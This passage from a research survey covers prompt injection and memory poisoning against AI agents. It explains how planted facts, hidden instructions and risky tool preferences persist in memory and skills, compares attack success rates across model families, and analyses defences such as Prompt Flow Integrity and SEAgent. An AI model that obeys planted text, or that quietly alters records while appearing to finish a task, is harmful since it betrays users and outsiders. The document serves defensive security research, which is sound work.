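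A harness can load a store into every session or search it only when something seems relevant. In Xie and colleagues' tests, text in automatically loaded stores always returned in later sessions, while text in searched stores returned about half the time. Moving planted text from a searched store to an automatically loaded one therefore helps the attacker by making the text more likely to return, even if its instruction level stays the same.

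The difference also limits how widely the reassuring results for unrelated tasks apply. Pulipaka and colleagues used a separate model to select relevant memories, but they note that ChatGPT places all saved memories in the model's input. A false memory would then be present during the spreadsheet task too, and it would have no effect only if the model ignored it. Where the harness searches by similarity, an attacker can reword the memory to resemble questions a user is likely to ask.

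The effect of a planted rule fades slowly over later sessions. In tests with Claude Code, Wang and colleagues inserted zero, two or four ordinary work sessions between the planting and the final task. Among cases where the agent initially retained the rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell from 70.0% with no intervening sessions to 60.0% after four with GPT-5, and from 62.5% to 50.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

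Li and colleagues tested false facts over as many as 20 requests. The attack success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the fact was only in the conversation, and from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill.

An attack that fails at first may succeed later even if the attacker does nothing more. The researchers took cases in which Qwen models had saved the malicious content but had not acted on it, and gave the models another request in a new session. For hidden instructions in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the share of saved attacks that had succeeded rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. For false facts, it rose from 60.7% to 94.3%. The second request had much less effect on attacks saved in skills, where the share for hidden instructions rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%.

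### Facts, preferences and the choice of tools

Once a model retrieves stored text, the text's effect depends on what the attacker is trying to change. Across all stages, Xie and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 73.6% of cases when planting a false fact, 35.5% when trying to change an action and 6.8% when planting a preference. The researchers suggest that a model can accept a fact as background knowledge, whereas a preference has to displace the criteria the model already uses to choose.

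Xu and colleagues found that stored preferences can be very effective in another setting. They took 36 tools from each of two software libraries, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and gave the agent a safe and a risky version of each. The attacker's stored preference favoured the risky version, although the system prompt favoured the safe one.

When the agent later received an ordinary task in a new session, it chose the risky tool in 97.2% to 100% of tests. It never chose that tool when its memory was empty or contained only harmless text. The researchers also tried to change the order of tool calls, for example by putting a transfer before the audit that should precede it, and succeeded in 52.8% to 69.4% of tests.

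The two results are compatible if a planted preference works best where the user has left a choice open. A traveller who asks for the cheapest hotel has given the agent a criterion that the preference would have to override. Someone who asks it to send an email has probably not said which email tool to use, and either version will complete the task. But this explanation is incomplete. Xu and colleagues also had users correct the agent after it chose the risky tool, and in every test it returned to that tool in later tasks.

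The system prompt helped the attacker by telling the agent to give stored preferences priority over its default guidelines, which a careful developer would not do. Without that instruction, the attack still succeeded at least 94.4% of the time. Adding 100 harmless memories reduced the success rate only to between 91.7% and 100%.

Changing which tool an agent uses can matter more than changing its answer. If the risky email tool sends copies to the attacker, a stored preference for that tool becomes privilege escalation the next time the user sends a message. Xu and colleagues measured only which tools the agent called, so their results show an opportunity for this harm but not whether it occurred.

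Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories were most effective when they looked like useful context, such as a user's constraint or a step in her usual workflow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved too few agent-action memories to test, so the researchers placed them in the store themselves. Once these memories were in its input, Claude used them in 60% of related tasks. Its resistance to saving false memories would therefore offer little protection if one got in another way, for instance through a different model that shares the store.

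### Which store is most dangerous

Averaged over the three strategies, Li and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 45.3% of cases through skills, about 40% through the conversation and about 35% through memory. Skills may be more dangerous because the agent uses them as instructions for doing a task, so a planted instruction appears among legitimate ones.

The most effective place to plant content depends on the attack and the model. False facts worked best in the same conversation, where they succeeded in 68.9% of cases, but closing the conversation removes them. Hidden instructions worked best through memory on Gemini 3 Flash (80.2%) and through skills on Gemini 3.1 Pro (92.6%). An operator who protected only the skills would leave Gemini 3 Flash exposed to hidden instructions in memory.

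Attacks that make an agent try to write to a store more often do not necessarily succeed more often. Models tried to save hidden instructions to memory in 84.1% of runs, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4% of runs. They tried to save false facts to skills in 65.6% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 58.8% of runs.

Together with Xie and colleagues' retrieval results, this suggests that a store is most dangerous when the harness loads it automatically and the agent treats it as guidance, as with a notes file of standing instructions. A searched archive of old conversations doesn't fully meet either condition, but it can still give the agent false information.

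The attacks also worked in OpenCode, where the file, database and web tools were real rather than simulated. They succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tests on Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% on DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Harm inside a correctly completed task

In an example from Wang and colleagues, an expense report names Northstar Travel as the company to be reimbursed. In the first session, the agent reads an imported note containing a rule to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and it saves the rule. The researchers then remove the note. When the user later asks for a summary of the report, the agent writes a complete one that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

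A test that checked only whether the agent had finished the job would count this as a success. *MemHarmBench* therefore separately measures whether the agent adopted the attacker's choice, whether it completed the legitimate task, and whether it behaved oddly, such as by looping or contradicting itself. The table covers attacks through imported content, and its rates are based only on cases in which the agent had retained the rule.

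| Agent and model | Adopted the attacker's choice | Failed to complete the task properly | Showed an anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 75.00% | 13.33% | 6.67% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.39% | 17.82% | 8.10% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 62.50% | 12.31% | 3.41% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.38% | 16.04% | 3.33% |

On average, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and behaved normally in 55.71% of cases. For attacks on code, data or configuration, the figure was 83.42%. In these attacks, the agent could write a sensible maintenance plan, with checks and approvals, that included one unauthorised setting.

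If tests in which the agent did not retain the rule count as failures, the adoption rates fall to between 49.5% and 62.5%. These figures are still inflated because the agent was asked to adopt the document's rules.

The 288 cases include harm to the agent's user, to the owner of a shared workspace and to outsiders, such as someone whose review score the agent changes. In OpenClaw, the attacker's choice prevailed in about 79% of retained cases against users, 65% against workspace owners and 80% against outsiders. An outsider cannot inspect the agent's memory and may never learn that it influenced the record.

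Text hidden in an image can have the same effect. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 5.5, a seller's picture on a web page contained a rule to rank a poor product first. The agent ranked that product first in a later session in 40.0% of trials, compared with 2.5% after seeing a clean picture and 42.5% after reading the rule as ordinary text.

These are all decisions in invented documents, so no money moved and no real records changed. Wang and colleagues also point out that an agent accepting a policy exception does not by itself establish privilege escalation, because the policy in that test allowed exceptions.

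*Plant, Persist, Trigger* supports the warning about task completion. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed users' tasks at almost the same rate (65.2% and 66.0%), but the attacks succeeded in 55.6% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash and 11.2% on Qwen3.5-Flash.

### Attempts on real websites

In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers reported that companies were already trying to plant content in assistants' memories. The researchers found over 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies used links that open an AI assistant with text already in its chat box.

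When the user sends the text that such a link pre-fills, the assistant receives the outsider's instruction as her own message, with user-level authority. A hidden instruction on a web page would instead arrive as tool output, which the assistant can distrust. If the pre-filled text asks the assistant to remember something, that is also a request users are entitled to make.

Microsoft's figures count attempts. They do not show how many people used the links, how many assistants saved the content or whether anyone received different advice as a result. Pulipaka and colleagues cite the report as evidence that these attacks are practical, but it is stronger evidence that companies have a motive to try them.

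Laboratory results are mixed on the likely effect. Pulipaka and colleagues found commercial claims among the easiest to plant, but planted preferences seldom changed decisions in Xie and colleagues' tests. A company might therefore gain more by having an assistant remember it as a reliable source, which is a claim of fact, than as the user's favourite. An assistant's provider could test this by tracing saved memories back to these links, deleting those memories from test copies of the accounts, and comparing the recommendations with and without them.

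## How success rates differ across model families

Published attack success rates for a single model can differ thirtyfold. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out the attacker's request in 90.2% of cases when connected to cloud, database and email tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate of 26.3% for GPT-5 on command-line tasks. In the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts.

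The attacks, tools and scoring differed each time, so only rates from the same study can show which model is more resistant.

### Results within each study

Several other sources compare recent models. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, planted instructions in the descriptions of an agent's tools. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tried to get wrong or harmful answers that still resembled proper ones. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents that do legal work, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that alter part of the user's task.

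Developers also publish results in system cards, the safety documents they release with a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 models.

The last column of the table shows whether the tests added any defence to the model's own training.

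| Study | Date | Attacker's goal | Models and attack success rates | Added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | March 2026 | Misuse the agent's privileges, for example to steal or destroy data | Step-by-step / planning agents: GPT-5 90.2% / 71.2%; Gemini 3 Flash 94.6% / 74.6%; Qwen3-Max 91.6% / 82.6%; DeepSeek-V3 85.8% / 87.8% | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues | March 2026 | Cause a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user | Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5%; Kimi K2 4.8%; Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.0%; Claude Opus 4.5 0.5% | None reported |
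| Liu and colleagues | May 2026 | Add a harmful action through a false tool description | GPT-4o 99.7%; Gemini 2.5 Pro preview 98.0%; DeepSeek R1 90.0%; Claude 4 Sonnet 89.7%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 89.3%; DeepSeek V3 84.8%; QWQ 32B 81.7%; Qwen3 32B 72.3% | No |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | May 2026 | Sabotage legal work, for example by redirecting confidential emails | GPT-5.2 66.2%; GPT-5.4 58.1%; Gemini 3 Pro 56.3%; Claude Sonnet 4.5 26.6%; Claude Opus 4.6 9.5% | Unclear |
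| Schneier on Security, quoting Anthropic | July 2026 | Get an agent to obey planted text within 15 attempts | GPT-5.5 20.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%; Muse Spark 16.5%; Claude Sonnet 5 5.9%; Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%; Claude Mythos 5 2.6%; Claude Opus 5 2.0% | Unclear |
| TechRepublic, on OpenAI's card | August 2026 | Get an agent to obey planted text | GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77%; GPT-5.6 Terra 3.32%; GPT-5.6 Luna 2.94% | Unclear |
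| Nguyen and colleagues | October 2026 | Steal data, alter files, gain access or weaken security | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview 41.9%; GPT-5 26.3%; Qwen2.5-32B 25.7%; Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.2%; Llama 3.1 8B 22.0%; GPT-5.4 12.6%; Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4% | No |
| Gong and colleagues | October 2026 | Get a wrong answer that resembles a correct one, within three attempts | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 51.3%; Kimi K3 36.2%; GLM-5.3 35.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol 33.0%; Claude Opus 5 19.2%; Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.6% | A system message marked outside text as untrusted |
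| *Beyond Instruction Override* | 2026 | Alter part of the user's task | DeepSeek V3.1 23.2%; Kimi K2.5 17.4% | No |

Attacks succeed least often against Claude models in most of these comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the hardest model to plant memories in when Pulipaka and colleagues tested six assistants. However, false tool descriptions worked on Claude 4 Sonnet in nine cases out of ten, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave wrong answers half as often as Claude Opus 5.

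GPT models resisted most attacks in the contest, but GPT-5.2 was the most vulnerable model in the legal tasks. Gemini's results depend heavily on the version. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the contest. When the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

Kimi has a lower rate than DeepSeek in the two rows that include both. The evidence on Llama is the weakest, because studies still mostly test its small or old versions. The rate at which Qwen models obeyed the attacker ranges from 10.4%, for a model with 4 billion parameters in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, to 53%, for Qwen3 VL 235B in the contest's rerun attacks.

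### Are abler models easier to attack?

Some researchers argue that a more capable model is easier to attack because it follows complicated instructions better, including an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues offer evidence for this from GrantBox, a test environment with 122 tools that carry sensitive privileges. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious ones, each with a plausible reason. They paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen malicious ones, which gave 500 attack cases per model and setting.

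The study used step-by-step agents, which choose each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, and planning agents, which write a complete plan before they start. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against step-by-step agents and 79.05% against planning agents. Tampering with someone's workspace, such as giving an unfinished task the wrong label, usually worked best. Attempts to destroy data or disrupt infrastructure more often led to a request for confirmation.

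Zhang and colleagues conclude that abler models tend to be more vulnerable, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had attack success rates above 90% in the step-by-step setting. But DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate in that setting and the highest among the planning agents, and the step-by-step gap between it and GPT-5 is only 22 cases out of 500. Planning reduced Gemini's rate by 20 percentage points, and the researchers suggest that abler models are better at keeping to a plan. If so, the skill that makes these models more vulnerable in the step-by-step setting also helps protect users when the agent plans first.

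Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they call the "paradox of capability". Their attacker publishes a new tool or alters the description of an existing one, which requires more access than an ordinary interface provides. The description presents a harmful action as a necessary step in using the tool. The researchers ran 32 test cases five times on each of eight models, and people checked the files and logs to confirm the harm. Altering a familiar tool worked in 95.2% of cases, and adding a new one worked in 82.8%.

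The ranking does not support the claim very well. GPT-4o had the highest rate, but it was two years old when the study appeared. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 are newer and generally stronger, and they had lower rates. Qwen3 32B had the lowest average because of its low rates in two of the six risk categories, unauthorised commands (15%) and bypassing permissions (48%). In the other four, its rates were between 81% and 98%.

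The researchers suggest that weaker models sometimes could not follow the attack's steps. This can happen, but Qwen3 completed 99% of the users' own requests in the two categories where it resisted best. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* gives a clearer example. The open model OSS-120B obeyed 30.9% of the planted instructions in legal tasks, a smaller share than GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, because its limited context made it miss some of them. It would probably miss some of the user's material too.

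Larger comparisons show little connection between how capable a model is and how often attacks on it succeed. In the contest, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

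Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The larger model was safer in the Llama and Gemma families but not in the Qwen family. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than both the newer GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

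The results on the legal tasks fit the claim even less well. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are all recent and powerful, yet attacks on GPT-5.4 and Gemini succeeded about six times as often as those on Claude.

### Developers' figures for current models

Anthropic's figures come from a benchmark of planted instructions it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Allowing up to 15 attempts raised the rates to 2.0% and 5.5%.

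These results show that newer and more capable models are not always more vulnerable. They also show a tenfold gap in success rates between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. But Anthropic helped design the test and may have trained its models against similar attacks, so an independent test could find a smaller gap.

In OpenAI's own test environments, Sol obeyed 3.77% of indirect attacks (instructions planted in outside content), but only about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. Sol's rate for indirect attacks was the highest of the three GPT-5.6 models in these tests, whereas Anthropic found Sol more robust than the other GPT-5.6 models. The ranking of one company's models can therefore depend on who designs the test.

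OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol, but that result does not show how well Astra resists text that an outsider plants in a document.

### Ability, training and harness

Safety training explains the gaps between recent models better than ability does. Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because models from the same developer had similar success rates, while equally able models from different developers did not. This evidence is indirect, since developers publish little about their training and differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence, because the same model, GPT-5-Mini, followed the instruction ranking more often after training.

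Training a model to resist injections may protect it only against attacks like those the training covered. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which is trained this way, followed unrelated planted instructions in 3.2% of Gong and colleagues' language tasks. When the planted instruction was to answer the user's question incorrectly, the rate was 36.7%.

The harness can also change a model's rate, but the size of the effect varies widely. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tested some models in two harnesses and found little difference, with rates of 66.2% and 65.0% for GPT-5.2, and 9.5% and 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But He and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 refuse a request at tool level and carry it out when the harness presented it as a user message.

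Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of task and attack that had succeeded in a simple command-line harness and tried them in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. This drop probably exaggerates the harness's effect, because the researchers retried only attacks that had worked once, and some would have failed on a second try in the original harness too. Dziemian and colleagues found that many of the attacks that succeeded in their contest failed when repeated on the same model.

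Differences in reasoning settings further complicate the comparison. Kimi K2 obeyed 30% of the contest's rerun attacks when it could reason before answering and 35% when it could not. In the *On Task, Off Track* tests, reasoning was off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but set to low for Claude, Gemini, GLM and Kimi. Some of the difference between these models may therefore come from the settings.

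### Injections that stay close to the user's task

Most tests measure whether a model will abandon the user's request for something unrelated. Gong and colleagues tested near-target attacks, which involve smaller changes. In one of their examples, a user wants an announcement for a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. A typical attack would instruct the model to print an unrelated word, whereas a near-target attack would instruct it to write the same announcement with a start time of 11 a.m.

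They define the set of near targets as

T = {a : d(a, y) ≤ ε} ∩ D.

Here y is a correct answer, d(a, y) measures how much answer a differs from y, ε is the largest difference allowed, and D is the set of incorrect or harmful answers. The researchers had a language model write targets that kept most of the correct answer, without setting a value for ε. They then removed targets that were neither incorrect nor harmful. Three experts examined 600 of the remaining targets and agreed with the classification in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the type.

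The researchers tested seven models on ten collections of language tasks and on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They gave each model the same three instructions per task for each type of target. The table shows how often at least one of the three succeeded.

| Model | Language: unrelated goal | Language: wrong answer | Language: harmful answer | AgentDojo: wrong result | AgentDyn: wrong result |
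|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% | 32.4% | 32.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% | 16.4% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% | 21.5% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% | 32.2% | 43.4% |

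The ranking changes with the target. Claude Opus 5 is fifth of seven at resisting unrelated goals in the language tasks but second at resisting wrong answers. It is first at resisting harmful answers, although its lead over Gemini is only about three of 1,399 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol falls from second to third or fourth. Gemini stays at or near the top throughout, and DeepSeek is last in every language column.

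The gaps between models change even more than their order. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini are almost equal on unrelated goals, but Sol gives the attacker's wrong answer more than three times as often as Gemini. A company that tested both models only on unrelated goals would miss this difference.

This fits the results of Watson and colleagues. Their falsification attacks always worked on GPT-4o, but only 30% of their instructions to abandon its task did. Near-target requests and falsification can both look like ordinary corrections.

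Some of these wrong results would do little damage. In one banking example, the attacker tries to raise a recurring payment from 50 to 51. In the agent columns, a matching tool call counts as a success without a check that it had its full effect. The results show that a model can resist obvious attacks and still accept a small false change, but they don't measure the damage such changes would do.

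### What a rate counts

A fixed set of attacks usually produces a lower success rate than attackers who adapt. Gong and colleagues wrote their instructions in advance and never changed them after a failure. The contest's participants could revise their attacks after every answer and could see the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn.

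The choice of judge can change a comparison too. In the *INFUSE* tests, GPT-4o-mini judged each run, and a program separately looked for traces of an attack, such as stolen files. GPT-4o-mini judged that GPT-5.4 had obeyed the attacker in 12.6% of runs and GPT-5 in 26.3%. The program found traces in 19.6% of runs for GPT-5.4 and 25.8% for GPT-5, a much smaller gap. GPT-4o-mini agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to miss successful attacks.

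A low rate may also be unrelated to resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.2% with the same judge, but many of its runs stopped early because they reached a cost limit. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a sign of robustness.

The number that a study divides by matters just as much. The contest produced 8,648 successful attacks. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Claude Opus 4.5's results vary in the same way:

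- 0.5% of all attempts on it succeeded.
- 2.5% of the attacks that had already beaten at least one model worked on it.
- 35.1% of the scenarios (13 of 37) had at least one successful attack on it.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.5% figure is the success rate of an average attempt, while 35.1% is the share of tasks that a large group of determined people could attack successfully at least once. Pedro and colleagues' 100% rates for database attacks cover only attacks already known to work.

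A success rate of zero should be reported with the number of attempts. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports that an attack on Claude Haiku failed in all 20 trials at each of five points in a task. Twenty failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%. Pooling the 100 trials would reduce that limit to about 4%.

The most encouraging result for a current model is that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. That estimate applies only to attacks similar to those tested.

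### Several stages and repeated attempts

A rate can describe one stage of an attack or the whole of it. If the injection, retrieval and use stages of a delayed attack succeed at rates of 27%, 60% and 50%, the overall success rate is

0.27 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.081, or about 8%.

A study that measured only the final stage would report a 50% success rate for this attack. The 99.8% that Pulipaka and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 and the 97.3% that He and colleagues report are also rates for a single stage, so neither is comparable with a rate for a complete attack.

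Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and n attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%. A model that resists more than 99% of single attempts could therefore still fail against someone who can try 100 times.

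But attempts are often not independent. A model that detects an attack once will probably detect it again, so repeating the same text adds little. In an extreme case, 0.9% of tasks might be vulnerable to every attempt and the rest to none. The average success rate would be 0.9%, but 100 attempts on one task would be no more likely to produce a success than a single attempt.

Claude Opus 4.5's results lie between these extremes. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks by Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* gives the same figures but limits them to coding. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The actual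 rate was close to this with ten attempts but much lower with 100, probably because some of the tasks that withstood the first ten attempts were much harder to attack.

An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

Attacks on different people's agents can also succeed or fail together. In the contest, slight variations of one text that presented the task as a simulation worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who finds such a text can reuse it against many companies, and companies that run the same model in a similar harness are likely to be vulnerable at the same time.

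## Which defences limit the damage

Even a model that resists more than 99% of attempts will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and the harm then depends on what the surrounding software allows. At the clinic, a check in the harness or the database could have stopped the change to the phone number, regardless of the model's output.

### The argument for enforcement outside the model

The case for such checks has three premises and a conclusion:

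1. A language model reads instructions and data in one stream of text.
2. Training makes the model less likely to obey the wrong text, but cannot guarantee that it won't.
3. An attacker can try repeatedly.
4. Software outside the model must therefore enforce permissions.

In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C compares the two attacks and concludes that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that limits what the system can do. He considers this more important than trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

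The claim about one stream is true of a single call to a model, but the harness controls what goes into each call. It can give outside text to one model and the powerful tools to another, so an agent built from several models can have a separation that no single model has.

The strongest evidence for relying on training is Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 5, which obeyed 0.2% of single injection attempts. Training also needs no list of rules for each tool, and it can help in unforeseen situations. If an action is minor and easy to reverse, an operator might reasonably accept a risk that small. But Opus 5 did much worse when Gong and colleagues kept their injections close to the user's task, so a low rate on one kind of attack doesn't guarantee the same on another.

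*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. It points to image recognition, where over a decade of research on inputs designed to fool models has not produced a full solution.

Repeated attempts helped attackers against Opus 5, though less than they would have if each attempt had been independent. A single planted text can also affect the agent several times within one task, because the model rereads it at every step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on an undefended agent in AgentDojo. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded in 60.53% of cases when the text arrived with the first result, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the fourth. Part of this decline may instead be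 because a late injection leaves the agent fewer steps to carry out the attacker's task.

The premises support external enforcement wherever an operator cannot accept even rare misuse. Training still helps, because an attack then has to get past both the model and the external check. If a model obeys 2% of attacks and the check misses 8% of the resulting calls, only 0.16% of attacks get through, provided the two failures are independent. The argument doesn't show that any particular check is correct, and a deterministic rule with a gap will fail every time an attacker uses that gap.

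### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues designed Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) to keep outside text away from the agent that holds the user's permissions. PFI splits the work between two agents. The trusted agent receives the user's request and has a privileged access token, which lets it use all the user's tools. The untrusted agent reads outside text, and its token lets it use at most harmless tools, such as a calculator, and by default none.

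When a tool returns untrusted data, the harness stores the data in a table and gives the trusted agent only a label, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can use the label in three ways:

- It can pass the label to a tool, and the harness substitutes the real data just before the tool runs.
- It can ask a fresh untrusted agent to process the data and return named fields, such as a date and a place. The harness replaces these with new labels.
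- It can ask to read the data as instructions, for example when the user wants it to follow an installation guide. The harness allows this only if the user approves.

The labels stop outside text from instructing the trusted agent, but the data behind a label can still do harm. An attacker's address is just as dangerous if the trusted agent sends an email to it without having read it. PFI therefore checks how the agent uses each label. Let U be the set of operations that the untrusted agent's token permits. If the trusted agent proposes operation t with arguments x, the harness alerts the user when

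x contains a data label and t ∉ U.

It also alerts the user when the final answer contains a label, because the untrusted agent shouldn't decide what the user is told. Each alert shows the data, where it came from and what the agent is about to do with it. These checks rely on the labels rather than a model's judgement, so rewording an attack doesn't help it get past them.

### The clinic's note under Prompt Flow Integrity

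Suppose the clinic's assistant used PFI when the receptionist asked for a summary of the new registration forms, one of which contains the patient's malicious note.

1. The trusted agent receives her request and calls the tool that fetches the forms.
2. The harness stores the text of the forms, records its source, and gives the trusted agent the label #DATA0.
3. The trusted agent cannot summarise a label, so it sends #DATA0 to an untrusted agent and asks for a summary.
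4. The untrusted agent reads the note and may try to obey it. Its token does not cover the update tool, so the phone number stays the same.
5. The harness stores the summary as #DATA1 and attaches the sources of everything the untrusted agent read.
6. The trusted agent puts #DATA1 in its answer. The harness alerts the receptionist that the answer contains text from outside.
7. If she approves, the harness replaces the label with the summary and shows it to her.

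The protection works even if the model in step 4 obeys the note completely. But the receptionist gets an alert for a routine summary, and she may tire of approving these alerts every morning. PFI lets users mark a source as always trusted. If she marked the forms this way, the harness would put their text directly into the trusted agent's input, and the next malicious note would reach the agent that can edit records.

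A request to update patients' contact details from the forms is harder to protect because it requires the update tool. The untrusted agent extracts a patient's name and a new number, and the trusted agent passes both labels to the tool. The alert shows her the source, but she has to notice that one patient's form is changing another patient's record. A more reliable defence would be an ordinary check in the update tool that rejects a change unless the record belongs to the patient who submitted the form.

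PFI also wouldn't stop the patient's first attempt, when he typed his request into the chat himself. PFI treats the user as trusted, so the trusted agent would act on his request with its full permissions. To stop him, the clinic would have to limit the privileged token to his own record whenever he is the user.

### Labels and forbidden paths

Ji and colleagues use mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules applies to every program. Their system, SEAgent, gives each tool five labels:

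| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical |
| What it does | Read, write or execute |
| How serious the effect is | Low, moderate or high |
| Whether its results are reliable | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Whether its results are private | General or personal |

Agents also have a label for reliability, and document databases have labels for reliability and privacy. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved so far, with an arrow for each transfer of information between them. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules. Each rule describes a path and the labels along it, and specifies whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

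One of the rules in Ji and colleagues' tests denies any path

tool A → … → tool B

if A returns unfiltered external data, B writes or executes something, and B's effect is moderate or serious. The dots stand for anything in between, so the rule still applies when one agent passes a request to another. In the smart home with a search agent from an unknown source, a similar rule blocks the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the door. SEAgent doesn't need to detect that the message between the agents is malicious.

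The outcome depends on how the developer labels the data. The clinic keeps its registration forms in its own database, so a developer might label the tool that reads them as local. The rule about external data would then not apply, even though patients wrote the text. If the developer labels the forms as external and unfiltered, the rule blocks the malicious update, but it also blocks every legitimate update based on a form. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a missing rule can let a harmful call through. PFI treats data as untrusted unless someone has labelled it trusted, so a missing label causes an extra alert.

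### Rules inside the database

A database can also control which stored text reaches the model. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* presents FlowGuard, which applies rules to the rows that contributed to each query result, whereas ordinary access control determines whether an account may read a table.

The database literature writes these contributions as a formula. If a result row o combines a₁ with b₁ and also a₁ with b₂, its provenance is

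prov(o) = a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂.

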